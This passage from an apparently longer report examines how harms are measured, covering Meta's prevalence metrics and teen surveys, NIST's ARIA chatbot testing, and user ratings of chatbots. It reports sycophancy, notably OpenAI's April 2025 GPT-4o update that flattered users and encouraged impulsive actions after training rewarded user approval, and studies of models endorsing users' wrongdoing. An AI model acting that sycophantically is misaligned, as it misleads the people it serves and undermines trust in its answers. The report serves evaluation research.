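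Prevalence is better than some other figures that companies quote. *Community Standards Enforcement Report, Third Quarter 2021* (Rosen, 2021) reported that, of the bullying content Instagram removed, the company found 83.2% before any user reported it. This "proactive rate" would be the same whether the company had missed a thousand other bullying posts or a million. *Hate Speech Prevalence Has Dropped by Almost 50% on Facebook* (Rosen, 2021) acknowledged this limitation and called prevalence "the most important metric". Prevalence counts views, so each harmful post adds to it in proportion to how often it is seen.

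Meta's *Measuring Prevalence of Violating Content on Facebook* (2019) compares measuring prevalence to measuring pollutants in the air. But governments decide which pollutants to measure, whereas Meta writes the rules whose violations it counts. If Meta began allowing an insult it had banned, prevalence would fall even if users saw the same posts. Meta's *Integrity Reports, Third Quarter 2025* (2025) refers to steps the company announced in January 2025 "to allow more speech", so anyone comparing figures from before and after that month should check which rules applied.

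Changes in labelling can also move the figure. In Meta's *Integrity Reports, H1 2026* (2026), the prevalence of nudity and sexual activity on Instagram rose from 0.06–0.07% to 0.09–0.11%. Meta attributed the rise to better training for reviewers and changes in how they work. Meta is also starting to use AI to measure prevalence. *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy‑Violating Content with ML‑Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling* (2026) describes such a system, in which a language model labels daily samples of views according to written policies. This makes frequent measurement cheaper, but even perfect labelling would miss harms that the policies don't cover.

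### What Instagram asked its users

Arturo Bejar led Facebook's work on user safety from 2009 to 2015. He returned in 2019 as a consultant to Instagram's well-being team, because his teenage daughter and her friends kept receiving unwanted sexual advances on social media. The team developed the Bad Experiences and Encounters Framework (BEEF) and used it to survey a random sample of users between 27 June and 8 July 2021. *7 Ways Meta is Harming Kids*, a report by the campaign group Center for Countering Digital Hate (CCDH), gives the sample size as almost 240,000 people.

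Slides from Meta (2024), which became a court exhibit that January, describe the survey's design. The survey covered 22 issues, and each respondent answered questions about five of them, chosen at random. One question was "Have you ever received unwanted sexual advances on Instagram?" Respondents could answer yes, within the past week; yes, but longer ago; or no.

Respondents who reported at least one recent experience answered questions about one of them, selected by the survey. They said where on Instagram it had happened, how often, what emotions it had caused and how long those emotions had lasted. They also said whether they had felt supported by Instagram and what they had done in response. People with nothing to report got questions on other subjects, so they could not finish early by answering "no".

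| Age | Reported at least one issue in the past week |
|---|---|
| 13–15 | 54.1% |
| 16–17 | 57.3% |
| 18–21 | 55.7% |
| 35–44 | 43.5% |
| 45 and over | 31.2% |
| All respondents | 51.6% |

The age figures are less certain than the total because only 67.5% of respondents finished the survey, and the question about age came last.

The survey's most quoted result, 51.6%, is a poor measure of harm. The 22 issues include seeing too many ads, having the app crash, and feeling that too few people saw one's posts. The total also depends on how many questions each person answered. If the issues were independent and each affected 13.5% of people a week, the total would be 35% with three questions, 51.6% with five, and 96% with all 22. The real differences would be smaller because bad experiences tend to happen to the same people, but a firm could still lower its total by asking each person fewer questions.

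Results for single issues avoid both problems. In the past week, 25.3% of respondents had witnessed hate, 11.9% had received unwanted sexual advances and 6.7% had seen someone harm themselves or threaten to, according to CCDH. Breaking the results down by sex also shows differences that a combined figure for teenagers would hide. Among 13 to 15 year olds, 27.4% of girls and 14.6% of boys had felt worse about themselves because of other people's posts, but more boys (14.4%) than girls (8.6%) had been bullied.

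### Why the two sets of numbers differ

For July to September 2021, Rosen reported a prevalence of 0.02% for hate speech on Instagram and 0.05–0.06% for bullying, the first time the company had published either figure. The survey overlapped with the start of that period, and a quarter of its respondents had witnessed hate within a week.

Part of the contrast comes from the units, since prevalence is a share of views and the survey result is a share of people. Suppose each user views 1,000 posts a week. At a prevalence of 0.02%, the average user sees 0.2 posts containing hate speech, and if those posts are spread evenly, about 18% of users see at least one. A company could therefore report both 0.02% and 18% from the same data. The gap between 0.02% and 25.3% is not proof of deception, but a company that publishes only the smaller number gives the public little idea of how many people are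 affected.

The more important difference is that Meta's rules define a violation, while users decide in the survey whether something was a bad experience. When Bejar's daughter posted about cars, someone commented "Get back to the kitchen." The comment upset her badly, but Bejar considered it far from breaking the rules. Meta's *Community Standards Enforcement Report* narrows the definition further for bullying by limiting prevalence to cases that a reviewer can recognise without a deeper understanding of the context, which a reviewer would usually need to understand a classmate's private joke.

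Prevalence also leaves out private messages on Instagram. Of the people who had received unwanted sexual advances, 68.6% said they had received them in direct messages. Meta could report perfect prevalence figures even if most of these advances continued.

It is unknown how much of the gap each factor explains. *Internal Instagram and Facebook Documents* (Bejar, 2023) includes an October 2021 email in which Bejar told Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, that the company did not know what share of the content people experienced as harassment, racism or misinformation broke its rules. Meta could have found out by asking respondents to identify the post that had bothered them and having reviewers label it. An internal page about an older Meta survey, the Tracking Reach of Integrity Problems Survey (TRIPS), lists linking answers to specific content as a goal for the following two years.

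Users' reports aren't a perfect guide to wrongdoing either, because a survey can show that people were distressed but not that somebody else behaved badly. In Bejar's earlier work at Facebook, half of the experiences that teenagers rated as most intense involved content that looked harmless to outsiders. One 16-year-old boy reported bullying over a post that read "I got contacts. No more glasses." It may have mocked him in a way only his friends would understand, or he may have pressed the wrong button.

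Surveys also miss harms that people don't notice. Someone who believes a false story about a medicine won't report having seen misinformation, but a trained reviewer might catch it. So there is good reason to use both methods, and Meta says it does. In *His Job Was to Make Instagram Safe for Teens* (Wall Street Journal, 2023), its spokesman Andy Stone called it absurd to suggest a conflict between surveys and prevalence: "We take actions based on both and work on both continues to this day." TRIPS supports him on one point, since it shows that the company was surveying users before BEEF. But Meta regularly published its prevalence figures and kept the survey results internal.

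### From a bad experience to a removed post

Bejar (2023), in *Written Testimony of Arturo Bejar*, told a Senate subcommittee how few bad experiences led to any action by Instagram. In a given week, 51% of users had one. Of those, 1% reported the content, and 2% of the people who reported it succeeded in getting it taken down. For a million users, that means:

| Stage | People |
|---|---|
| Had a bad experience | 510,000 |
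| Reported the content | 5,100 |
| Got it taken down | 102 |

These numbers exaggerate the failure somewhat. Nobody can report an app crash as abusive content, and removing a post would not help someone who finds the app too commercial. Bejar's email also doesn't explain where the 1% and 2% come from. But the conclusion doesn't depend on the exact figures. If only 200,000 of the 510,000 had experienced something they could report, 5,100 reports would still be less than 3% of that number.

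Counts of reports and removals are therefore nearly useless for estimating how many people a platform harms. Like the benefits office's count of successful appeals, they also depend on how easy it is to complain. Before 2015, Bejar's team at Facebook rewrote the reporting form for 13 and 14 year olds in language it had tested with teenagers. The share who completed the form rose from 11% to 82%, even though the new form had more steps. A company that judged itself by the number of complaints would have concluded that it was doing worse.

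### How 24.4% became 13%

Bejar told Zuckerberg in an email that 24.4% of 13- to 15-year-olds had received unwanted advances in the past week. He later gave the figure as 13%, although the survey's questions and answers had not changed. According to his notes, the first figure was a share of those who had reported some bad experience, and the second was a share of everyone in the age group.

Take 1,000 respondents aged 13 to 15. At the survey's rate of 54.1%, 541 of them had a bad experience. If 132 had received unwanted advances, the two shares are:

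132 / 541 = 24.4%

132 / 1,000 = 13.2%

The same correction reduces the email's other two figures for this age group, from 21.8% to about 12% for being bullied and from 39.4% to about 21% for feeling worse about oneself. Both results fit the separate rates for girls and boys in the slides, which makes the explanation more convincing. It remains unclear whether the survey asked everyone their age. Bejar's notes say it asked only people who had a bad experience, but the slides describe asking the others too, which seems necessary for calculating the 54.1%.

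The lower figure is still alarming, but the error nearly doubled the most serious number in an email to the chief executive. The mistake would have been easy to spot if the table had given the number of people behind each percentage.

### Wording, recall and severity

*His Job Was to Make Instagram Safe for Teens* reports that Stone, speaking for Meta, objected that the survey covered users worldwide and did not precisely define unwanted advances. He is right that the 13% is not an American figure and that "unwanted sexual advances" could mean anything from a clumsy compliment to a demand for naked photographs. But vague wording does not necessarily inflate the result, because a 13-year-old who gets a message from a stranger asking what she is wearing may not think of it as a sexual advance.

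The question about bullying was more specific. It asked whether anyone had insulted or disrespected the respondent, contacted them inappropriately, damaged their reputation, threatened them, or left them out. Respondents had less to interpret, but a "yes" could mean either a rude remark or a threat. Asking about each behaviour separately would avoid both vague wording and combined answers, but would make the survey longer. For unwanted advances, the questions might cover sexual comments, requests for sexual images, receiving such images, and requests to meet. Bejar's proposal for a compulsory survey keeps the undefined phrase "unwanted sexual advances", so Meta could raise the same objection to it.

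The recall period matters just as much. People often remember an upsetting event as more recent than it was, so they report it in the wrong week. To reduce this error, TRIPS and BEEF both offered the answer "Yes, but more than 7 days ago", which lets people report an older experience without saying it happened in the past week.

Survey results for different recall periods are hard to compare. Suppose 13% of teenagers receive unwanted advances each week. If the same teenagers receive them every week, the four-week rate is also 13%. If each week's victims are a new random selection, the four-week rate is 1 − 0.87⁴, or 43%, and the 26-week rate is 97%. People also forget minor incidents over longer periods. TIME (2025) reported a survey by campaign groups in which nearly 60% of 13- to 15-year-olds had encountered unsafe content and unwanted messages on Instagram within six months. That six-month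 figure neither confirms nor contradicts the BEEF results. A firm can exploit this difficulty by switching to a shorter recall period and announcing that the rate has fallen.

Even a well-worded question needs a measure of severity. The BEEF analysts multiplied the share of users who had experienced each issue by how often it had happened to them, which ranked "too many ads" first, ahead of witnessing bullying. They also counted any answer of "10+" as ten, so a girl who received 50 sexual messages in a week counted the same as one who received ten. The follow-up questions gave better evidence of severity. For example, 51.7% of people who had been bullied said it had at least somewhat discouraged them from posting, according to CCDH. For each issue and age group, a company could publish how many people felt bad for more than a day, closed the app or talked to a parent.

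The sample can also hide severe harm, because a survey inside an app reaches only people who still use it. Suppose 130 of 1,000 teenagers on Instagram receive unwanted advances, and 30 of them leave the app as a result. The 970 who remain include 100 victims, so the measured rate falls from 13% to 10.3% even though the same number of teenagers were harmed.

### Who runs the survey

A firm can measure some things that outsiders can't. Almost 240,000 respondents each answered five of 22 questions. If the answers were spread evenly, each question got about 55,000, enough to estimate a rate of 11.9% to within about 0.3 percentage points. Instagram could also combine the answers with its records of how people used the app.

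The most useful part of the survey was a holdout group of users who had not received the well-being team's recent changes. Comparing them with everyone else shows whether the changes affected people's experience. Users with the changes were significantly less likely to report disturbing violent images or difficulty posting, but more likely to worry about how Instagram used their data. This comparison is much stronger evidence than a fall in complaints, because news events and school holidays affect both groups alike.

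But a firm that runs the survey can also withhold the results. Bejar told the Journal that Meta's staff made him remove all the survey data from a post for colleagues and describe the problem as hypothetical. Meta later stopped running the survey behind BEEF and laid off most of the people who had worked on it, according to *His Job Was to Make Instagram Safe for Teens*.

A more recent accusation of this kind came at a U.S. Senate hearing in September 2025, where a senator relayed whistleblowers' allegation that Meta had told researchers to avoid questions that might lead teenagers to talk about harm. Meta denied curtailing research and said the allegation rested on a few examples "stitched together to fit a predetermined and false narrative". One of the witnesses, Savage (2025), called this response untruthful in *Questions for the Record for Cayce Savage*. If the allegation is right, Meta's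 later surveys could show less harm simply because researchers asked about less of it.

Bejar wants regulators to make companies survey teenagers continuously and publish the results every quarter, broken down by age, gender and part of the app. This would make bad results harder to hide. It would also give companies more reason to influence the wording and the sample, especially if they are already in court. Meta, for example, plans to appeal a $567 million order over harm to children (Huamani and Schuettler, 2026, *A New Mexico judge ordered new child safeguards for Meta*).

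One of his proposals is to impose penalties if fewer than 90% of teenagers say that they know what to do when something bad happens and that doing it helps. Meta could reach 90% by advertising its reporting tools, without reducing the number of unwanted advances teenagers receive. The rate of unwanted advances would be a better target, provided somebody outside Meta controlled the survey questions.

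### Surveys without the firm

For *Measurement of American adolescents' experiences of online harms*, Lee, Lim and colleagues (2026) surveyed 482 Americans aged 13 to 17 between February and December 2025. They used a probability sample, selecting people at random instead of relying on volunteers. The survey asked about 20 online platforms and covered the previous four weeks. Online or offline, 29.6% of the adolescents had experienced harassment directly, and 29.1% of girls and 15.5% of boys had felt worse about themselves because of other people's posts or messages.

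Asking about life offline supplies a baseline, which the BEEF questions lacked:

| Experience in the past four weeks | Online | Offline |
|---|---|---|
| Saw unwanted sexual images | 13.5% | 2.0% |
| Saw violent imagery | 10.5% | 1.6% |
| Saw content encouraging self-harm | 9.6% | 5.1% |

Comparing platforms is also useful, because a company can't easily dismiss its result as ordinary teenage life if a rival does much better on the same question. Of the adolescents who used TikTok, 42.8% blamed it for disrupting their sleep. The figures were 28.3% for Instagram, 11.3% for text messaging and 0.6% for email. But adolescents who already sleep badly may use TikTok more, so the figures don't prove that TikTok itself causes the difference.

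The main weakness is the small sample. With 482 respondents, the margin of error for the 13.5% is about three percentage points, and it is larger for any single age group or platform. To have an 80% chance of detecting a fall from 13.5% to 11%, researchers would need about 2,700 adolescents in each of two surveys. A small national survey can find common harms, but it is unlikely to show whether one firm's new safety feature worked.

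Repeated surveys can at least track trends. The Neely Social Media Index regularly surveys a panel of American adults about whether they have witnessed or experienced something on each platform in the past 28 days that affected them negatively. *How negative experiences on social media changed in the last 12 months* reports that the share who had on at least one platform fell from about a third in early 2023 to 26.75% a year later. The rate dropped by 21% among Facebook users and 34% among TikTok users. It rose slightly among Instagram users, but that increase could have been due to chance. More than a fifth of X users reported a negative experience, the highest rate of any platform.

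The survey's analysts considered whether panel members had learned to answer "no" to avoid follow-up questions. They thought this unlikely because the rate had fallen on some platforms but not others. They suggested that some platforms had reduced bad experiences by showing less political content. This is plausible, but the survey had no holdout group to test it.

A fall may also have nothing to do with a platform. The experiences respondents described changed with the news, from a school shooting in Nashville to the war in Gaza. In early 2023, Nextdoor, an app for neighbours, tied with X and Facebook for the highest rate of negative experiences. The open-ended answers showed that its users' experiences were different in kind. Many involved learning about local crime, which is unpleasant but can help people stay safe.

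An outside body could keep most of the advantages of a company's survey if the company only sent the invitations, to a random sample of users that included a holdout group and people who had recently left. The outside body would choose the questions, receive the answers directly and publish them whatever the results. Under the same arrangement with a chatbot company, it could ask users of two model versions whether, in the past seven days, they had delayed seeing a doctor or lost money because of something the chatbot told them. If the company assigned the versions at random, a difference in the answers would be evidence of the model's effect on users.

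## Testing systems with people and checking that ratings track harm

A survey depends on what people noticed and remember. Researchers can also watch people use a system, keep the transcript, and compare what users thought of an answer with what it contained. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) tried this in a pilot, ARIA 0.1 (Assessing Risks and Impacts of AI). NIST published enough detail for outsiders to recalculate the scores, which depend very little on whether users said they had been harmed.

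### What NIST tested

Schwartz, Waters and colleagues (2024) explain the reasoning for testing systems with people in *The Assessing Risks and Impacts of AI (ARIA) Program Evaluation Design Document*. A benchmark only shows whether a system produces a harmful output. Evaluators also need to know whether anyone sees that output, how that person understands it, whether they act on it and what happens then.

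Five organisations submitted seven applications, according to Amironesei, Godil and colleagues (2025) in *Assessing Risks and Impacts of AI (ARIA)*, the report on the pilot. All were chatbots, and NIST tested them in three scenarios:

| Scenario | What the application should do | What the scenario stands in for |
|---|---|---|
| TV Spoilers | Discuss a series without giving away the plot | Leaks of private, proprietary or dangerous information |
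| Meal Planner | Respect the user's diet and preferences | Risks of personalisation, such as harmful bias |
| Pathfinder | Give correct travel information | False statements made with confidence |

These proxies let NIST test systems with people without putting the participants in much danger, but each proxy needs its own evidence that it tracks the harm it stands for. For example, a chatbot that doesn't reveal the ending of *Friends* might still reveal someone's address.

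There were three kinds of test. In model testing, an engineer ran a short script with three prompts about television, eight about meals and five about travel. In red teaming, people tried to make the applications break their rules, for example by getting driving directions from San Diego to Honolulu. In field testing, people used the applications normally until they had what they needed, then filled in a questionnaire. *Branching Out* (Greenberg, Hall and colleagues, 2025) reports 51 red teamers and 19 field testers.

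Nineteen people are too few to rule out even fairly common harms. If all 19 had used the same application and none had come to harm, the true rate could still be as high as 15%, since 0.85¹⁹ is about 0.05.

Seven annotators then labelled the 508 dialogues. One question was whether the application had violated a "guardrail", either by releasing something it should have withheld or by withholding something it should have released. The appendices from NIST (2025) give two sets of answers, from before and after calibration, which normally means training annotators to apply a question in the same way:

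| | Violation | No violation | Share of violations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before calibration | 185 | 445 | 29% |
| After calibration | 49 | 218 | 18% |

Before calibration, the annotators also recorded 111 cases in which they could not tell whether there was a violation. The share of violations before calibration would be 25% if none of those cases were violations and 40% if all were. The two sets differ in size, so part of the fall may come from which dialogues they include. Still, a firm running its own test could report a fall of more than a third after changing only its annotators' instructions. It could check how much of the fall was real by relabelling a sample of old transcripts under the new instructions. Calibration can also erase useful disagreements, such as those between groups of raters who find different answers unsafe.

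### How the scores add up

NIST combined the results in the Contextual Robustness Index, or CoRIx. It is a measurement tree, in which individual answers and labels are the leaves and each higher point summarises the points below it. Scores run from 0 to 10, and higher means riskier. The published scores for three of the applications fit the following rules:

1. For field testing, take the mean of the annotators' items and the median of the users' items.
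2. Take the mean of those two numbers.
3. Do the same for red teaming, but with the mean of the users' items. Model testing has only annotators' items.
4. The overall score is the highest of the three test results.

| | Travel | TV | Meals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Field testing, annotators | 3.06 | 3.58 | 3.56 |
| Field testing, users | 1.67 | 5.00 | 2.03 |
| Field testing, combined | 2.36 | 4.29 | 2.80 |
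| Red teaming | 2.88 | 3.55 | 3.39 |
| Model testing | 0.72 | 2.29 | 6.30 |
| Overall | 2.88 | 4.29 | 6.30 |

Taking the maximum in the last step is a good way to keep a bad result from being averaged away. The mean of the meal planner's three results is 4.16, which would have hidden how badly it did in model testing. Greenberg and colleagues suggest several reasons for the discrepancy. Users may have missed problems that annotators caught, the model may handle scripted prompts poorly, or the script may not resemble real use. They also warn that the high score came from a small sample. Chance variation in a small sample can inflate the maximum, but investigating a false alarm does less damage than overlooking a real fault.

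Taking the maximum can hide changes in the lower scores, though. The meal planner's field-test score could double to 5.60 and its overall score would still be 6.30. NIST also averages serious faults with trivial ones before it takes the maximum. In the travel application's field test, annotators gave superfluous information a score of 7.41 and guardrail violations 3.42. Because both count equally, superfluous information added more than twice as much to the "risk" as guardrail violations did.

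The overall score also covers less than the programme's name implies. NIST's *AI Evaluations* (2024) said ARIA would show organisations whether their systems will be "valid, reliable, safe, secure, private or fair" in use. The pilot scored only validity and reliability, roughly whether an application does what it is meant to do, so a firm could not honestly cite a 2.88 as evidence that its product is safe. It also could not claim to have beaten the TV application, because NIST says scores for different applications and tasks are not comparable.

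### What the median hides

The users' scores for field testing come from five questions:

| Question | TV | Travel |
|---|---|---|
| Was the information helpful? | 5.00 | 1.67 |
| Was it accurate? | 1.67 | 3.33 |
| Was it complete? | 5.00 | 1.67 |
| Was it satisfying? | 5.00 | 1.67 |
| Did the application reveal spoilers, or give false travel information? | 0.00 | 3.33 |
| Median | 5.00 | 1.67 |

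To interpret these scores, readers need to convert them back into answers. The first four questions used a seven-point scale, and the last used a four-point scale from "strongly disagree" to "strongly agree". The scores fit a linear conversion. A score of 5.00 is the midpoint of the seven-point scale, and 1.67 is one step from the best answer. On the four-point scale, 0.00 means "strongly disagree" and 3.33 means "disagree".

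The typical TV tester found the application only moderately helpful but was sure that it had not spoiled anything, so the 5.00 measures disappointment. The typical travel tester was pleased with the application and disagreed, though not strongly, that it had given false information. Neither result suggests that most testers experienced the harm in question, and the 3.33 is less alarming than it looks.

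The more serious problem is that the answer to the last question makes no difference to the median, because three questions about general quality can always outweigh one about harm. If every travel tester had strongly agreed that the application gave false information, the five scores would have been 1.67, 1.67, 1.67, 3.33 and 10, and the median would still have been 1.67. The TV application's median would also have stayed at 5.00 whatever its testers said about spoilers.

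Greenberg and colleagues list the median among the methods used to summarise testers' answers to each question, but it can also hide harm to individual testers. If five of nine testers strongly disagree that a recipe contained something they can't eat, the median is 0, even if the other four strongly agree. For a person with a nut allergy, the useful figure is the proportion of testers who reported the problem, which is four out of nine.

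Testers and annotators may also disagree about the same kind of failure. In the TV field test, annotators' score for guardrail violations was 3.26, while testers' score for spoilers was 0.00. One possible reason is that guardrail violations also include withholding harmless information. Another is that people who haven't seen a series can't always recognise a spoiler. Similarly, someone planning a trip may not discover that a bus route doesn't exist until they try to take it.

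Greenberg and colleagues offer a stricter way of comparing two trees that have the same structure. The first counts as no riskier than the second only if its score is equal or lower at every point *k*:

M₁ ≤ M₂ if Fₖ(M₁) ≤ Fₖ(M₂) for every k

Under this rule, a firm could not call an update an improvement if users reported more false information, even if they found it much more helpful. But with dozens of items and few testers, almost any update will score worse on some item by chance, so the rule needs margins of error, which the pilot's scores did not have.

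In September 2026, NIST published a planning manual that outlines the parts of an ARIA-style evaluation. NIST does not set thresholds or certify products. *NIST Launches ARIA to Redefine How AI Is Evaluated*, from GovCIO Media & Research, reports that NIST officials expect future versions to let agencies and industries adjust the scores to their own tolerance for risk. That flexibility would help a hospital that cares more about false information than about style, but a firm could use it to pick the summary that makes its product look best. Anyone who adopts the method should publish the tree and its rules before testing begins, and score the question about harm separately.

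### Harms that build up over time

Even a good field test can miss harms that take weeks to develop. *Towards interactive evaluations for interaction harms in human-AI systems* (Ibrahim, Huang and colleagues, 2025) describes a student who talks to an AI companion every day for several months. Each answer would pass a standard safety test, but the student gradually comes to depend on the companion and lets it shape their decisions.

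Tests can miss harms partly because they sample fewer replies than a user may receive. Consider a chatbot that encourages users to put off seeing a doctor in one of every 200 replies about their health. A test with 100 prompts has a 61% chance of finding nothing (0.995¹⁰⁰). Someone who receives 20 replies about their health a day for a month can expect three bad ones. A larger test would catch this fault.

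Testing prompts separately would miss the student's case, however many were used, because none of the answers is bad on its own. Ibrahim and colleagues describe three ways such harm can arise. Small biases can add up, as when slightly slanted advice shapes a manager's hiring decisions. Warm replies can create emotional attachment. Some behaviour, such as a model claiming to have human desires, appears only after a few turns. Standard tests also tend to be designed around a single kind of user, although models can respond differently to people with different dialects or apparent identities.

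Interactive evaluation examines whole exchanges and their effects on people. It can be controlled, with participants assigned to different systems, or retrospective, using existing chat logs. Ibrahim and colleagues recommend writing down the suspected causal path in advance. For the companion, it might run from training that rewards empathy, to very warm replies, to reliance on the chatbot, to a delay in getting professional help. The evaluators then know to vary the warmth of the replies and measure the delay.

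They propose measuring changes in people's beliefs and feelings, what people do during and after the conversation, and the quality of what they produce. For example, an evaluator could count how often users revise a chatbot's draft, record whether they follow its advice, and later use a standard questionnaire to check whether they regret the decision.

This kind of testing is slow and expensive, and it can expose participants to the harm under study. Simulated users avoid both problems, but they tend to understate the differences between people, especially in marginalised groups. As a compromise, Ibrahim and colleagues suggest establishing in experiments with people that a pattern of replies does harm, then searching for that pattern automatically. They acknowledge that experiments on individuals can miss wider effects, such as changes in how a profession works. Their paper is a proposal,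 so it does not show how many more harms interactive tests would find.

### The update that users liked

Chatbot companies already collect thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from real conversations. These ratings are plentiful and easy to collect, but they can be a misleading sign of whether users are better off, as OpenAI discovered in April 2025.

On 24 and 25 April, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT. About 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*. The new version was sycophantic, meaning it flattered users and agreed with them too readily. It also validated their doubts, fuelled anger and encouraged impulsive actions. By Sunday 27 April, OpenAI could see that something was wrong. It changed the model's instructions that night and began restoring the previous version on Monday, a process that took about 24 hours.

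OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that, during training, the company scores a model's answers on several signals and makes high-scoring answers more likely. The update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that this and other changes, each of which had looked beneficial by itself, together weakened the main signal that had limited sycophancy.

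Invented numbers show how this can happen. An honest answer scores 0.8 on the main signal and 0.5 on approval, and a flattering one scores 0.6 and 0.9. If approval has a weight of *v*, the totals are:

honest: 0.8(1 − v) + 0.5v = 0.8 − 0.3v

flattering: 0.6(1 − v) + 0.9v = 0.6 + 0.3v

Training favours the flattering answer once the weight *v* is more than a third. Raising *v* from 0.3 to 0.4 therefore switches training from favouring the honest answer to favouring the flattering one, though neither answer has changed.

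OpenAI's standard evaluations of the update looked good, but none of those required for release measured sycophancy. In an A/B test, the small group of users who received the new model seemed to like it. Some expert testers said that the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off. OpenAI trusted the users' ratings over the testers' doubts and released the update, a decision it later called "the wrong call".

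OpenAI's A/B test could not have settled the question because it measured approval, and the fault was that the model won approval in the wrong way. Using the same ratings for training and testing made this worse, because a model that has learned to please people will score well on a test of whether it pleases them. OpenAI has since promised to block releases over behavioural problems even when A/B tests look good. Its account is unusually frank, but it gives no figures from the tests and no estimate of how many people the update harmed.

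### Experiments on flattery

*Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2025) tests experimentally whether people prefer answers that make them behave worse. The researchers first measured how often 11 models endorse what users have done, using 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a conflict and ask whether they were in the wrong. The community had judged every poster to be in the wrong, but the models' answers contradicted that verdict in 51% of cases.

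The models also endorsed 47% of statements about problematic behaviour, such as deceiving someone. This figure excludes answers that took no explicit position. A typical model took an explicit position on about 1,430 of more than 6,000 statements, so it explicitly endorsed only about a tenth of the whole set. Models still endorsed people's actions more than humans did when the other answers were included, but a firm could make its model look better or worse by choosing which denominator to report.

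Two experiments then measured the effects on people. In the first, 804 participants imagined themselves in a conflict and read an AI answer that either supported them or told them they were wrong. In the second, 800 participants discussed a real conflict from their own lives with a chatbot for eight rounds. The researchers instructed one version of the chatbot to treat the participant's actions as justified and the other to treat them as unjustified. The table compares the ratings of people who got the sycophantic version with those of the others.

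| | Imagined conflict | Real conflict |
|---|---|---|
| Belief that they were in the right | +62% | +25% |
| Willingness to repair the relationship | −28% | −10% |
| Rating of the answers' quality | +9% | +9% |
| Likelihood of using the AI again | +13% | +13% |

A company that chose between these chatbots by user ratings would choose the one that left people less willing to apologise. Asking users whether the chatbot was fair would not help either, because participants called the sycophantic version "objective" or "fair" about as often as the other one.

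The design somewhat exaggerates the case against ordinary chatbots, because the comparison chatbot was instructed to find fault with people. Part of each difference may come from this criticism, which could have made people more apologetic and lowered the ratings they gave. A third group with a balanced chatbot, or with none, would separate the effect of the criticism from that of the ordinary chatbot. The second experiment also used deliberately ambiguous conflicts, so some participants may have been right not to apologise. Both experiments measured intentions immediately after the conversation, so they can't show whether anyone's relationship suffered.

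Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) reported similar results in *Science*, under the same title, from three experiments with 2,405 people. The repetition makes it unlikely that the preference for flattery is a fluke, but it does not establish how much lasting harm flattery does.

### Conversations that people may regret

Evidence from everyday use points the same way. Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge*, analysed 1.5 million conversations with Claude, the chatbot made by Anthropic, where two of the study's four authors work. They looked for conversations that could disempower users in one of three ways:

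- by distorting their beliefs about reality, for example by confirming that somebody is persecuting them
- by making value judgements for them, such as declaring a partner "toxic"
- by taking over actions that ought to reflect their own values, such as writing every message in a romance

Using an automated tool to rate the conversations protected users' privacy. The most common severe problem, distortion of reality, appeared in fewer than one in 1,000 conversations, or fewer than 1,500 in the sample. Rates were much higher in conversations about relationships and lifestyle. About one conversation in 300 showed signs that the user was severely vulnerable, which makes harm more likely but is not itself a harm.

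The researchers then examined a separate set of conversations that users had rated. Conversations with moderate or severe potential for disempowerment had a higher share of thumbs-up ratings than the baseline, for all three types of disempowerment. The researchers also tested a preference model, which predicts which answers people would favour and provides a signal for training. Although its developers had trained it to favour helpful, honest and harmless answers, it sometimes scored the more disempowering answer higher.

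The word "potential" matters because the tool analyzed single conversations, which usually didn't show what happened afterwards. Someone who asks for a ready-made message may be happy to have sent it, and Sharma and colleagues accept that many people may simply like to defer. People who rate conversations may also differ from those who don't. The study found that such conversations became more common between late 2024 and late 2025, but the mix of people giving feedback may have changed over that period.

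But a few users did return and describe what had happened. Some regretted sending messages the AI had drafted, with comments such as "it wasn't me". Instant ratings miss regret that comes later. If 80 of 100 people approve of a draft and 30 of them regret sending it a week later, the company's records will still show 80% approval unless it asks again.

### Publishing only the most popular version

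Ratings become even less informative when a firm can choose which ones to publish. Chatbot Arena is a leaderboard where people compare two answers without knowing which models wrote them and vote for the better one. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh and colleagues, 2025), which Greenberg and colleagues cite in discussing inflated scores, examined selective submission to this leaderboard, where a developer tests several versions of a model and publishes only the best result.

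A developer can raise its published win rate by testing several versions of a model and reporting only the best result. If ten versions would each win half their votes in the long run, and each receives 1,000 votes, the standard error of each win rate is about 1.6 percentage points. The best of the ten results is on average 1.54 standard errors above the true value, so the developer can expect to publish a win rate of about 52.4%, compared with 50% for a rival that submits a single, equally good model.

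Collecting new votes for the winning version would remove this advantage, because the luck would not carry over. The second problem would remain. When the versions really do differ, the developer will tend to pick the one voters like most, which may be the most sycophantic one if voters like flattery. A leaderboard could limit the first problem by publishing the result of every version tested, but it would need evidence other than votes to deal with the second.

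### Asking what happened

The simplest improvement is to ask about events. "Did the plan include a place that was closed or did not exist?" is a factual question, unlike "Were you satisfied with the travel plan?", which calls for a judgement about the chatbot. NIST's question about harm also asked about events, although counts of "yes", "no" and "don't know" would be easier to interpret than degrees of agreement. The answers need to be reported separately so that high ratings for pleasant but irrelevant qualities can't offset them.

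Timing matters as much as wording, because many people can't answer such questions when the conversation ends. A traveller should get the question after the trip, and someone who asked about a symptom should get it a few weeks later. Researchers could extend the experiments on flattery in the same way, by asking participants after a month whether they had apologised and whether they were still on speaking terms with the other person. With the participants' permission, researchers could also ask the other person the same questions, since that person has no reason to defend the chatbot.

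Some users don't respond to follow-up surveys, and those who were harmed may be the least willing to reply. If 1,400 of 2,000 users respond and 42 report a harm, the rate among respondents is 3%. Among all 2,000, it could be anywhere from 2.1%, if none of the missing users were harmed, to 32.1%, if all of them were. Neither extreme is likely, and researchers can narrow the range by paying a random sample of the missing users to respond.

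An evaluator can then test whether ratings track harm. In an invented example, a company randomly assigns 4,000 users to two versions of a financial advice chatbot. It records their ratings immediately and asks four weeks later whether they paid a fee or lost money because of the advice. It checks answers from a sample of volunteers against their bank statements.

| | Version 1 | Version 2 |
|---|---|---|
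| Users | 2,000 | 2,000 |
| Gave a thumbs-up | 1,600 (80%) | 1,720 (86%) |
| Lost money | 60 (3%) | 100 (5%) |
| Lost money after giving a thumbs-up | 45 | 92 |

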